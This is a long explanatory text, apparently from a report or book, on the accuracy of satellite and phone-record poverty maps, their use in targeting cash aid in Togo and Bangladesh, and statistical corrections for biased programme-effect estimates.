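The models also generally underestimated wealth in urban places and overestimated it in rural ones, probably because of shrinkage, the tendency of predictions to lie too close to the average. The maps ranked cities too low relative to the countryside where poverty was mostly rural, but too high where many city-dwellers were poor. In the second case, a programme using the maps could miss poor neighbourhoods that have paved roads and large buildings.

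Aiken and colleagues tried shifting the urban and rural predictions so that each group's average matched the survey. This helped in some countries, but it depended on reliable labels for which places were urban. It also can't improve the ranking within either group, since it moves every place in the group by the same amount. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping*, tried models that take account of location, which improved accuracy overall but only marginally in the areas where earlier models had done badly. They concluded that the field needs more representative training data and better remotely sensed proxies, especially for poor and rural regions.

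### Checking a map against an imprecise survey

All these scores use survey estimates as the true values, but those estimates can be far off because a survey may include only a few dozen households in an area. This noise can make a good map look worse than it is. If true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across areas and survey errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect map would reach an R² of only 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

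Noise can also make a worse method look better. Let e be the survey's error for an area. When a researcher scores a map against the survey, the average squared error is

apparent error = true error + variance of e − 2 × covariance of e with the prediction

The variance is the same for every method, so it does not affect their ranking. The covariance does, because a flexible method may fit the survey's mistakes as well as the real pattern. Suppose the variance of e is 25. Method A has a true error of 16 and does not fit the noise, so its apparent error is 16 + 25 = 41. Method B has a true error of 20 and reproduces half of each survey mistake. Its covariance with e is 12.5, so its apparent error is 20 + 25 − 2 × 12.5 = 20, about half of Method A's, even though its true error is higher. Testing on areas whose survey data the model has not seen removes this problem, though the scores remain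 noisy.

In *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) avoided noisy ground truth by using a survey of 2.8 million households, the 2015 Mexican Intercensal Survey. According to the World Bank's summary of the work, *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, they treated the whole survey as if it were a census, so they knew the "true" poverty rate of each municipality. They then drew 500 smaller samples from it, made maps from each sample by several methods, and compared the maps with the known rates.

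The benchmarks were older statistical methods. One uses a household survey to estimate how welfare depends on characteristics that a census also records, then simulates the welfare of every household in the census. The machine-learning method was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The economists gave it census averages for each municipality, publicly available geographic data, or both.

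The version that used only public geographic data was the closest to common practice, and it did poorly when checked against the true rates. In the study's working paper, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) also reported that this version was no better than traditional methods at directing aid to poor areas. They found that the usual check against survey estimates could mislead researchers about which method was best.

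The two versions differ on machine learning. In 2023 the economists thought it could rival the traditional methods if it had good census data. By 2025 they had found that, given the same data, it produced more biased estimates than those methods did, particularly for the poorest areas. In both versions they found the geographic data inadequate, and the 2025 paper gives that data's limited predictive power as the main reason the modern approach fell short.

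This is strong evidence that agreement with a survey is not enough reason to trust a map. It is weaker evidence against image-based maps in general, because the experiment covered one country and used ready-made geographic data for whole municipalities rather than features that a neural network extracted from detailed images. Mexico also has an unusually good census, and traditional methods have less useful data in places where the last census is 15 years old.

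Some researchers score satellite maps against the output of another model. Salas (2026) trained a model on Mexican census data to reproduce official poverty figures, with an R² of about 0.84, and then used satellite data to predict that model's estimates on a fine grid. The satellite model's R² of 0.68 measures agreement with the census model, including its mistakes, rather than with observed poverty.

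### The right order at the wrong level

Papers in this literature use "R²" for two different statistics. One is the R² defined in the first section, which penalises any gap between a prediction and the truth. The other is the squared correlation, r², which measures only how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. If three districts have wealth scores of 20, 40 and 60 and a model predicts 40, 60 and 80, then r² is a perfect 1. But R² is 1 − 1,200 / 800 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. The World Bank summary lists the failure of r² to detect systematic error as another reason the usual checks can mislead.

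The distinction matters most when a model enters a country that supplied none of its training data. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) report both statistics for Tempov, a model they released in April 2026 and trained on 42,993 survey locations in 34 African countries. When the training data included surveys from the target country and year, R² was 0.63 and r² was 0.68. When they left the target country out, r² stayed above 0.65, so Tempov could still rank places in an unfamiliar country from poor to rich fairly well, but its estimates of their absolute wealth were less reliable.

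For their map, Chi and colleagues rescaled wealth and the input data within each country so that the average place in every country scores zero. Their model therefore never has to predict whether one country is richer than another, and leaving a country out of training tests only how well the model predicts differences within that country. They then used national GDP per head to convert the scores to dollars. In 30 richer countries, the dollar estimates explained 59% of the variation in official regional GDP per head but were generally too high. Chi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the World Bank's national figures, which are higher than those in the regional accounts they used for the comparison. The satellite data could not correct the error because each country's overall level came from the national figures.

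### Tracking change over a decade

Most places that were poor ten years ago are still relatively poor, so a map can be accurate in two different years and still contain no information about what changed between them. Across 33 countries with repeated surveys, Chi and colleagues found that regional wealth estimates from the previous survey typically explained 81% of the variation in the latest ones. They also paired surveys from as far back as 2000 with input data mostly from 2018, and warn that their map is better suited to estimating long-run wealth than to studying how poverty changes.

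A formula shows why change is so much harder. Suppose a model has the same R² in both years, wealth varies equally between places in both, and the model is right about the average change. Let ρ be the correlation between a place's true wealth in the two years, and c the correlation between the model's errors in the two years. Then

R² for change = 1 − (1 − R²)(1 − c) / (1 − ρ)

If earlier wealth explains 81% of the variation in later wealth, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.9. A model with an R² of 0.75 in each year, and unrelated errors, would have an R² for change of 1 − 0.25 / 0.1 = −1.5, because its errors would be larger than the real differences in growth. The model would do better than assuming that every place changed by the same amount only if its errors in the two years had a correlation above 0.6, so that most of the error cancelled when the researcher subtracted one year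 from the other.

Seasons often cause errors that do not cancel. A field is green after rain and brown a few months later, and a model may mistake the difference for economic change. Zheng and colleagues designed Tempov to ignore such differences. Before showing it any wealth data, they trained it on three million pairs of images from about 250,000 settlements. Each pair showed the same place in different seasons of the same year, and the training rewarded the model for producing matching summaries of the two images. They then adjusted a small part of the model to predict wealth, giving less weight to survey values that seemed noisy.

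The researchers tested Tempov in Malawi and Mozambique, where pairs of censuses ten years apart recorded assets in the same small areas. Older models trained on the full census data predicted wealth in a single year reasonably well, but many were close to random at predicting how it changed over the decade. Tempov predicted the change much better, though its score dropped sharply when it was trained on less of the earlier census.

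| What Tempov predicted | Malawi, 2008–18 | Mozambique, 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in a single year, with full censuses (R²) | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Change over the decade, with full censuses (R²) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Change over the decade, with the full recent census and 5% of the older one (R²) | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The best results therefore required two full censuses with matching locations and comparable questions about assets, which most poor countries lack. DHS surveys rarely cover the same villages twice, and the programme's standard index is not comparable over time, so Zheng and colleagues had to build their own index from the survey answers. The scores for change also come from the same two countries and decades as the training data, so they do not show how well Tempov would measure change in the next decade or in a third country.

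### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using these maps to rank places, as long as the places are large and varied enough. A government can reasonably use them to identify its poorest districts, and Tempov's results suggest that this works even in a country without its own training data. To compare neighbouring villages or the districts of one city, a government should ask for the map's accuracy within that group, because the national accuracy figure will probably be too optimistic.

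Estimates of wealth levels need recent ground-truth data from the country itself. In Mozambique, using 2007 census figures unchanged to estimate wealth in 2017 would have given an R² of −0.71. But the new sample can be fairly small if an older census exists. In Malawi, Zheng and colleagues trained Tempov on the 2008 census and then added 144 locations from a 2016 survey, a tenth of the survey's total. Tempov was then about as accurate as rival models that used the whole survey. Mapping all of Africa took only about three hours of computing, so the main constraint is survey data, which cuts to survey programmes are making scarcer. Even with good surveys, Tempov's estimates are of an asset index, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it on the income or consumption data behind official poverty rates.

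Estimates of how wealth changes over time have the weakest support. Zheng and colleagues have published a map of wealth gains and losses across Africa between 2015 and 2025, in squares 6 km wide. They found that it broadly agreed with national GDP trends in eight countries, but this can't show whether the differences within a country are right. The training data contain no survey later than 2014 for Angola, Chad, Comoros and Namibia, so every local change on the map in those countries is an extrapolation. A mapped decline there is a good reason to send interviewers before deciding whether to move a budget.

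## Deciding who receives aid from satellite maps and phone records

In November 2020 the government of Togo began sending cash to poor villagers it had selected using a satellite wealth map and mobile phone records. Poorer countries have no income records for most of their people, so officials often rely on a proxy means test. They ask each household about its size, housing and possessions, and use the answers to predict how much it consumes. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). When the pandemic arrived, Togo had no register with the information needed for such a test and no time to build one.

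### How Togo chose its recipients

The programme, Novissi, began in April 2020 by paying people around Lomé, Togo's capital, where lockdown had stopped many from working. The government used occupations recorded in the voter registry to select people in informal jobs such as hairdressing and taxi driving. About 510,000 people received roughly $10 every two weeks. But informal workers in the capital are not the poorest people in Togo. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly extend the programme to the rural poor.

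The satellite map determined which areas qualified. The researchers averaged the published map of 2.4 km squares by Chi and colleagues over each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government then limited the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons. The map had closely matched survey measures of the cantons' asset wealth, but its correlation with their average consumption was only 0.57, meaning it accounted for about a third of the variation. However, the survey behind this figure was not designed to represent single cantons.

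Phone records determined who received money within those cantons. In September 2020 the researchers surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers and matched their answers to the phone companies' records, which show when, where and to whom a person makes calls, but not what anyone says. The researchers summarised each person's records in about a thousand statistics, such as the number of contacts, the share of calls at night and the size of mobile money payments. They trained a model to predict consumption from these statistics and ran it on other subscribers. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered, so the money went to those with the lowest predicted consumption.

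### How many poor people the method missed

The exclusion error is the share of poor people whom a programme wrongly turns away. To measure it, Aiken and colleagues counted the poorest 29% of people in a survey as poor and used each method to select 29%, so the number of poor people missed equalled the number of better-off people included. They tested the methods in the 100 cantons and in a hypothetical nationwide programme.

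| How the programme selects people | Poor people missed, 100 cantons | Poor people missed, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
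| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |

In the 100 cantons, phone records identified the poor better than every alternative available to the government, but still missed more than half of them. Their advantage almost disappeared in the nationwide test, where simply paying farm workers did slightly better. Across a whole country, a person's location and occupation are strong indicators of poverty. Phone records help most within a poor area, where neighbours have similar jobs and can't be distinguished by location.

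The test behind the 53% figure compared the phone model's predictions with predicted consumption, whereas the nationwide test used measured consumption. The researchers could not measure consumption over the phone, so they predicted it from 12 household characteristics, using a formula that explains 48% of the variation in consumption. World Bank researchers have found that formulas of this kind fail in a crisis, because housing and possessions barely change when incomes drop. A family that lost its income in the lockdown but kept its motorcycle could look no poorer than before in both the data used to train the phone model and the data used to test it.

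### People without phones

These error rates exclude people without phones, who could not receive aid under any of the methods because Novissi paid through mobile money. In a survey from 2018–19, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Some people could borrow a phone, since Novissi let several SIM cards register through the same handset. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person per day on average, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. Aiken and colleagues found that targeting by phone records did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for household heads with a matching phone number.

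Many people with phones never reached the algorithm either. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of them succeeded, often after several attempts. Only about 29% of voters therefore registered, and even a perfect algorithm could not have helped the other 71%.

### How quickly the predictions age

In Togo, the researchers trained their model on a survey completed just before the rural payments began. To see what would have happened without this recent survey, they trained another model on the 2018–19 survey and used it to select people in 2020. The share of selected people who were poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on whether the phone records were also out of date. This drop is nearly as large as the gain from using phone records instead of choosing by area. Some of it may not be due to the age of the data, because the older survey also differed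 in covering the whole country and using face-to-face interviews.

Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed 505 phone users in Haiti. A model trained on 2018 data explained only 19% of the variation in household wealth that year, and 13% when the researchers applied it to data collected about two years later. In rural areas, the model's ranking of households had almost no relationship to their actual wealth.

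The researchers suggest several reasons for the decline. Some households had become richer or poorer relative to others, and the pandemic had changed where people went and how they used their phones. People were also moving to apps such as WhatsApp, which ordinary call records don't cover. Someone who switches to WhatsApp looks less active in those records without having become any poorer, because the records now capture less of what they do. It is unclear whether retraining would have helped. According to the paper's abstract, a model trained on the later data did better than the old one, but in the results table it did worse, with an R² of 0.10.

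### What happens when people learn the rule

An eligibility rule can change the behaviour it relies on. Suppose a score gives weight β to some phone habit, and changing that habit by an amount m costs a person ½cm² in effort. If each point of score is worth one unit to them, they gain βm from the change, and their best choice is

m = β / c, which moves the score by β² / c.

Doubling the weight on a habit therefore quadruples the distortion, and habits that are easy to change (with a small c) distort the score most. A rule based only on phone spending would be easy to game, because anyone can make fewer calls for a month.

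Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how people in Kenya respond to being scored from their phone data. They built an app that resembled the ones lenders use to score borrowers, and rewarded participants if the app classified them as high earners. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) summarises the results. Participants who could see the weights tended to change their habits in ways that raised their score, though by very different amounts. Those who could not see the weights often failed to do so. Rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to change classified people more accurately than standard ones.

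Keeping an eligibility rule secret may reduce gaming, but people who are refused aid may reasonably want to know why. In Novissi's first rural round, people had little chance to manipulate their scores because the model used phone records from before registration opened. Later rounds would not have this protection, since people could change their phone use between payments.

### Comparing phone records with surveys and village meetings

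In 2023 GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) used the programme to compare phone records with a proxy means test and with community selection, in which 12 to 25 residents met to agree on the poorest households in their neighbourhood. The researchers measured consumption in 5,006 households and checked how many of the poorest 21% each method found.

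| | Proxy means test | Phone records | Community selection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor households found | 52% | 32% | 26% | 21% |
| Cost of screening one more household | $1.25 | about zero | $2.33 | – |
| Benefit, compared with perfect selection at no cost | 58.5% | 45.1% | 38.8% | 32.6% |

Phone records performed much worse in Bangladesh than in Togo, even though the researchers trained a new model on local data. The model's household rankings had a correlation of 0.23 with true consumption, compared with 0.44 in the Togo data. One likely reason is that the Bangladeshi households all came from a small and fairly uniform region. Missing phones were not the main problem, since only 4% of households had none and they were no poorer than the rest. A model using both phone records and household characteristics generally did no better than the proxy means test.

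The last row of the table accounts for screening costs, which reduce the money left for recipients. The proxy means test would have left $229 for each selected household, and phone records $236. The calculation also gives more weight to money that reaches poorer people, so a small sum counts eight times as much for someone who consumes half as much. On this measure, the test's accuracy easily outweighed the $7 difference.

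In Togo, phone records did slightly better, achieving 68.1% of the possible benefit compared with 65.7%. The programme there had a similar budget but would have had to screen twice as many households, at an assumed $4 each. The comparison also favoured phone records because it left out households without a usable phone number.

The better choice therefore depends largely on the budget per household screened. If a proxy means test costs $4 per household, phone records do more good below a budget of about $15 per household in Bangladesh and $51 in Togo. The researchers applied these two cutoffs to the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. Under both cutoffs, the proxy means test was better in 66 countries and phone records were better in 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on which cutoff was used.

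The figures for both methods need qualification. The researchers fitted their proxy means test to fresh local data, which real programmes rarely have. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock) examines how the accuracy of such tests changes over time in six countries, and the Bangladesh study cites its estimate that accuracy falls by 9 percentage points for each year the data are out of date. Phone records are nearly free only if programmes don't have to ask applicants for consent to use them. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022), a study of an Afghan programme, notes that collecting consent would add a cost for each applicant.

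Residents of the Bangladeshi villages were 35 percentage points more likely to call community selection fair than to call selection by phone records fair. But this gap may have little to do with the methods themselves, because the two schemes paid very different amounts at different times, and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

### Errors at the poverty line

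Programmes like these use predictions to decide who receives aid. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that the usual practice is to assign money as if the predictions were exact. This matters most near the cut-off, where a small error can reverse the decision.

Pettersson and colleagues fitted a satellite model of wealth to African neighbourhoods. It has an R² of 0.75, but its median 90% interval is 28.7 points wide. Around the average wealth score of about 32, that interval runs from about 18 to 47. With a poverty line at 20, the model could not confidently rule out that an average neighbourhood was poor.

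When the researchers classified every neighbourhood by its single best estimate, they wrongly placed 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. These rates imply that about 35 in every 100 neighbourhoods were poor. An aid agency using the estimates would miss 7 of those 35 and fund 9 of the other 65. Shrinkage can lift predictions for poor neighbourhoods over the line, which probably explains their higher error rate.

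### Deciding only where the evidence is clear

Pettersson and colleagues' remedy is to leave some neighbourhoods undecided. Their model gives each neighbourhood a low estimate, L, and a high estimate, U. The method uses a calibration sample to work out how far to trust them. For an error limit of 5% on each side of the line, it works as follows:

1. Divide the calibration sample into neighbourhoods that are truly poor and those that are not.
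2. Among the poor ones, find the value that L exceeds in only 5% of cases. Call it a. Any new neighbourhood with L above a counts as not poor.
3. Set aside the non-poor neighbourhoods that this rule already classifies correctly. Among the remaining non-poor ones, find the value that U falls below in only 5% of cases. Call it b. Any new neighbourhood that has not passed the first rule and has U below b counts as poor.
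4. Leave every other neighbourhood undecided.

(The exact formula adjusts the 5% slightly for the size of the sample.)

Suppose the cutoff, *a*, is 16. A neighbourhood with a low estimate of 17 then counts as not poor, even though its range includes scores below the poverty line, because few poor neighbourhoods have a low estimate that high. Standard intervals are more cautious because they also guard against errors that would not affect the decision, such as mistaking a score of 60 for one of 90.

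| Method | Poor neighbourhoods judged not poor | Other neighbourhoods judged poor | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard calibrated intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Calibration on each side of the line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

The new method classifies twice as many neighbourhoods as standard calibrated intervals while keeping both error rates at 5%. Those rates are shares of all neighbourhoods, including the ones it leaves undecided. Of the neighbourhoods it classifies, it gets about 7% wrong (0.05 / 0.693).

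### Surveying the doubtful places

Pettersson and colleagues propose sending interviewers to the other 31%, in a procedure called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). The aid agency first chooses the largest share of poor neighbourhoods it is willing to miss, which determines a. It then gives nothing to neighbourhoods classified as not poor, pays those classified as poor without surveying them, and surveys the rest before deciding.

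The choice of b involves a trade-off. A lower b means more visits, while a higher b means more payments to neighbourhoods that are not poor. SAFE tries a range of settings on the calibration sample and keeps the one that should deliver the most aid per eligible neighbourhood. A simple version of the calculation is

aid per funded neighbourhood = (budget − cost per visit × number visited) / number funded.

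The researchers simulated the procedure in 17 countries, each time using a model trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods were eligible, each visit cost 100, and the budget was just enough to visit every neighbourhood once. An agency that knew which neighbourhoods were eligible without any visits could give each of them 400. Visiting every neighbourhood would leave no money to hand out. Sharing the budget equally among all neighbourhoods, without visits, would give each one 100.

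The researchers tested limits from 0 to 30% on the share of poor neighbourhoods that an agency would accept missing. At every limit, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average across the countries, than any other strategy an agency could use in practice. As the limit rose, SAFE came closer to the result an agency would get with perfect knowledge.

The advantage of predictions over a full survey depends heavily on the assumed budget. With ten times as much money, visiting every neighbourhood would use only a tenth of the budget, and the programme would achieve 90% of what it could with perfect knowledge. As in Bangladesh, replacing surveys with predictions is most worthwhile when there is little money for each place screened.

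### What the error limits depend on

Like the model's 90% intervals, the 5% limits hold only if the calibration sample resembles the places where the agency uses the method. If a government electrifies poor villages after the researchers collect the sample, the old values of a and b may be wrong. Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend a small, recent survey in each region, repeated as conditions change. A 5% limit on missed poor neighbourhoods requires at least 20 poor neighbourhoods in the sample.

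The limits also apply only on average. If a fifth of poor neighbourhoods are urban, a method that misses a quarter of those but none of the rural ones would still meet the 5% limit. This concern is realistic because Aiken and colleagues found in their ten-country study that satellite maps often misjudge towns relative to the countryside. An agency could set separate limits for urban and rural areas, but it would need enough survey data from each.

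The same procedure could work with phone records, but calibrating it on a sample of phone users would not protect people without phones. A sample collected before people learn the rule would also stop resembling the applicants once they began to change their habits, so a programme that makes repeated payments would need new survey data after the rule comes into use.

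## Judging whether a programme worked from satellite images

To find out whether a programme reduced poverty, researchers compare places that received it with similar places that did not. The strongest design is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the programme. Surveying every village in a trial is expensive, so many researchers now estimate the results from satellite images. But a model that ranks villages well by wealth can still give a poor estimate of the programme's effect, usually one that is too small.

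### The two-step method

Researchers first train a model to predict wealth from satellite images, using places outside the trial that have both images and survey data. They then apply the model to the trial villages and report the difference in average predicted wealth between villages with and without the programme. Rambachan and colleagues reviewed papers from 2015 to 2024 in leading economics journals that used satellite or similar data to measure outcomes. Half used this two-step method, and the rest followed a similar logic without an explicit formula.

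Suppose the images contain no information about wealth. The model's best prediction for every village is then the overall average, so the predictions are identical in the two groups. The estimated effect is therefore zero, whatever the programme did, and the estimate looks very precise.

A milder version of the same problem occurs even when the images are informative, because the model's predictions shrink toward the average. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of a place with a wealth score of 80. If the training data contain one such place and thousands that score about 70, the model will predict something closer to 70, because that keeps its expected error low. More survey data would not fully fix this. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate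 Extreme Values II* (2025), noise in the inputs is enough to cause shrinkage even when the training data are balanced and every label is correct. Noise in night lights lowers the estimated GDP-lights elasticity in the same way.

### From shrinkage to a smaller effect

Let Y be a village's true wealth and Ŷ its predicted wealth, and suppose that

Ŷ = kY + m + e

where k is a number between 0 and 1, m is a constant, and e is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the programme. The average prediction is then k × (average wealth) + m in each group. Subtracting one group from the other removes m and leaves

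estimated effect = k × true effect.

If k is 0.6, a true gain of 5 points looks like a gain of 3. Economists call this attenuation. A larger trial does not help, because it only makes the estimate more precise around 3. In some simulations by Rambachan and colleagues, based on Ugandan forests and Indian villages, the two-step method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 25% of the time for the forests and never for the villages.

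Attenuation can reverse the sign of an average effect if k differs between groups. Suppose coastal villages gain 6 points and have a k of 0.2, while an equal number of inland villages lose 2 points and have a k of 0.8. The true average is a gain of 2 points. The predictions show a gain of 1.2 on the coast and a loss of 1.6 inland, which average to a loss of 0.2.

Pettersson and colleagues estimate k and m from a calibration sample and replace each prediction Ŷ with (Ŷ − m) / k. For a model of wealth at about 69,000 African survey sites, k averaged 0.79. They also tried Tweedie's correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. In simulations with known effects, a one-point increase in the true effect raised the estimate by 0.54 points without correction, 1.01 with the linear correction and 1.00 with Tweedie's. Once corrected, one published map could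 be used to evaluate many trials without new surveys.

The correction works only if k is the same in the trial region. If k is 0.4 there, a true gain of 5 points looks like 2, and dividing by 0.6 gives 3.3, which is a third too low. Pettersson and colleagues' tests on African data could not reveal this problem, because they split the survey sites at random between training, calibration and testing. They also compared villages in districts that had aid projects with villages in other districts. That comparison shows that the correction recovers existing differences between places, but it does not show whether the correction recovers changes caused by a programme.

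### When a model learns only what stays the same

A model that detects long-standing wealth can still miss a recent gain. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, describes a model that predicts consumption from phone records by identifying who lives in a wealthy area. A cash grant does not change where recipients live, so the model would find no effect even if they were eating much better. Reich cites a trial of cash transfers in Togo in which surveys detected an effect but phone-based predictions did not.

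In a real dataset that Reich used to calibrate simulations, fixed differences between units accounted for 92% of the variation. A model that captured those differences perfectly and nothing else would have an R² of 0.92 but would estimate every programme's effect as zero.

Reich's diagnostic requires outcomes for the same people or places at two dates, without any programme in between. The researcher fits

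change in prediction = b × change in outcome + noise

and becomes suspicious if b is small. Suppose k is 0.8 for differences between villages but b is only 0.3. If the model responds to a programme as it does to ordinary changes, a true gain of 5 points will look like 1.5, and dividing by 0.8 will raise this only to 1.9. Dividing by b would give the right answer, but the assumption that programmes and ordinary changes leave similar traces is a conjecture. Reich tested the method only on simulated data.

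### Wealth changes the image

The two-step method comes from research on surrogates, which are early measurements that lie on the path from a programme to its final result. For example, a training course might raise employment after one year, which might then raise earnings after ten. Researchers can use employment, the surrogate, to predict earnings without waiting a decade. Satellite images instead show effects of the outcome, such as the better house a family builds after it gets richer. Rambachan and colleagues call such measures post-outcome.

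Surrogate: programme → trace → target

Post-outcome: programme → target → trace

The direction matters because it determines what researchers can expect to stay the same between the trial and the places where they trained the model. Let X be the trace, Y the target, and D whether a place had the programme. The two-step method assumes that

P(Y | X, trial) = P(Y | X, elsewhere),

so a given image implies the same chance of poverty everywhere. Measurement stability is the assumption that

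P(X | Y, D, trial) = P(X | Y, D, elsewhere),

so places that are equally poor, and have the same programme status, produce the same range of images in both samples. Poverty rates and programme effects can differ. Stability is most believable when the same satellite covers both samples and they have similar seasons, soils and land use.

The satellite from the first section, which detects lights in 80% of non-poor villages and 20% of poor ones, shows the difference. Where the researchers trained their model, half the villages were poor, so a dim village was poor with probability 0.8 and a lit one with probability 0.2. Now suppose a programme cuts poverty from 50% to 40%. Half the villages without the programme are lit, compared with 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of those with it. The two-step method predicts these poverty rates:

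without the programme: 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 50%

with the programme: 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 46.4%

The estimated fall is 3.6 points, but the true fall is 10. As in the richer region in the first section, the old odds are wrong because poverty has become rarer. The bias would therefore remain even if researchers randomly assigned villages to the training sample and the trial, as long as the training villages did not receive the programme.

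The estimate is 0.36 of the true effect, which matches the R² of the village odds. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this match holds in general for yes-or-no outcomes under their assumptions. The attenuation factor, the fraction of the true effect that the estimate captures, is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcome. For the best possible predictor, this ratio equals R², so a model with an R² of 0.75 would miss a quarter of a programme's effect.

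### Combining the trial with outside data

Rambachan and colleagues use the trial to measure how the programme changes the trace, and outside data to measure how the target changes it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect is a ratio:

effect on poverty = (dim share with programme − dim share without) / (dim share of poor villages elsewhere − dim share of non-poor villages elsewhere)

In the example, this gives (0.44 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.10, the correct 10-point fall. The researchers don't need poverty data from the trial, and the outside villages don't need to have had the programme.

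Researchers can use a model's prediction as the trace. The denominator then equals k, so in this simple case the method gives the same answer as Pettersson and colleagues' linear correction. A k estimated in one region can therefore be safely used in another when the same difference in wealth leaves an equally strong trace in both. If k is 0.4 in one region and 0.6 in another, the same difference in wealth leaves a fainter trace in the first, perhaps because rich and poor families there build with the same materials.

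If none of the outside villages had the programme, the method also requires that the programme affects the image only through the outcome:

P(X | Y, with programme) = P(X | Y, without programme)

Reich's phone model breaks this condition, because people who have just become richer still look poor in its predictions.

A real satellite image contains thousands of numbers, which researchers must first reduce to a score. Any score gives the right answer on average in a large sample, provided the assumptions hold and the score differs between poor and non-poor places. The method comes with two diagnostic tests:

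- The relevance test checks that the denominator is clearly different from zero, which guards against the magnified errors described in the first section.
- The overidentification test calculates the effect with two different scores. A gap too large to be chance means that at least one assumption is wrong.

The overidentification test can't be run when the trace has only two values, lit or dim, because every score then gives the same estimate. Where the test can be run, it is easy to pass if the estimates are imprecise.

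### Two trials in India

In Andhra Pradesh, a lottery decided which subdistricts would receive biometric payment cards early. Direct measures of poverty existed for all 291 subdistricts in the study, so Rambachan and colleagues could hide the outcomes for 155 of them, including all the early recipients, and try to recover the cards' effect from satellite images. For three measures of poverty, their estimates had the same sign as those from the full data and were similar in size. They calculate that this approach could save $3 million on surveys at $0.50 per person.

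This is encouraging, but not a demanding test. None of the three image-based estimates differs from zero by more than chance could explain. For example, the cards appeared to reduce the share of villages with very low consumption by 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. With this much uncertainty, two methods can agree even if one is substantially biased. For the consumption measure, there was also borderline evidence that the cards affected the images directly.

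In the other trial, Jack and colleagues offered to pay farmers in Punjab not to burn crop residue. Surveyors made spot checks, but burning is brief and they could not time their visits to catch it. The trial therefore relied on a model that classified fields as burned or unburned from satellite images. Rambachan and colleagues compared methods using the spot checks as their outside data.

| Method | Increase in unburned fields (percentage points) | Standard error |
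|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Combined samples, most precise score | 14.2 | 7.8 |
| Combined samples, simple score | 19.3 | 9.9 |

The preferred estimate, 14.2, implies that the two-step method understated the effect by 47%. The assumptions behind it are fairly convincing here, because charred soil changes particular infrared bands in a way that should not depend on who owns the field or whether they signed a contract. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 29, which includes both zero and the two-step estimate. The two scores differ by 5 points and still pass the overidentification test.

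The spot checks may also cause an error in the opposite direction. If some fields recorded as unburned had in fact burned when the surveyors weren't checking, burned and unburned fields would look too similar in the outside data. This would make the denominator too small and the corrected effect too large. No one has direct measurements from the whole trial that could settle the matter.

### Prediction-powered inference

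Researchers who can afford some surveys in the trial have another option, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They predict the outcome everywhere, survey a small sample, and use the errors in that sample to correct the average:

estimated average = average prediction in unsurveyed places + average of (truth − prediction) in surveyed places

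To estimate a programme's effect, researchers use surveys to correct the predictions separately for places with and without it. Suppose the predictions show a gain of 3 points. Compared with the surveys, they are on average 1.5 points too low in villages with the programme and 0.5 points too high in the others. The corrected gain is 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 points.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for using this method. The surveyed places must be representative of the population under study, the model must be trained on separate data, and its inputs must be available everywhere. The model does not have to be accurate, and the sensing mechanism does not have to be stable. But if researchers train the model on the same surveys they use for the correction, its errors look too small and the confidence intervals become too narrow.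 Song and colleagues warn that researchers can rarely confirm the first two conditions from data alone, so they have to design the study to meet them.

With bad predictions, the estimate stays unbiased but may be no more precise than one from the surveys alone. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues report that a refined version of the method improves on the surveys only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of surveyed places. With 27 villages, the correlation must be above 0.2.

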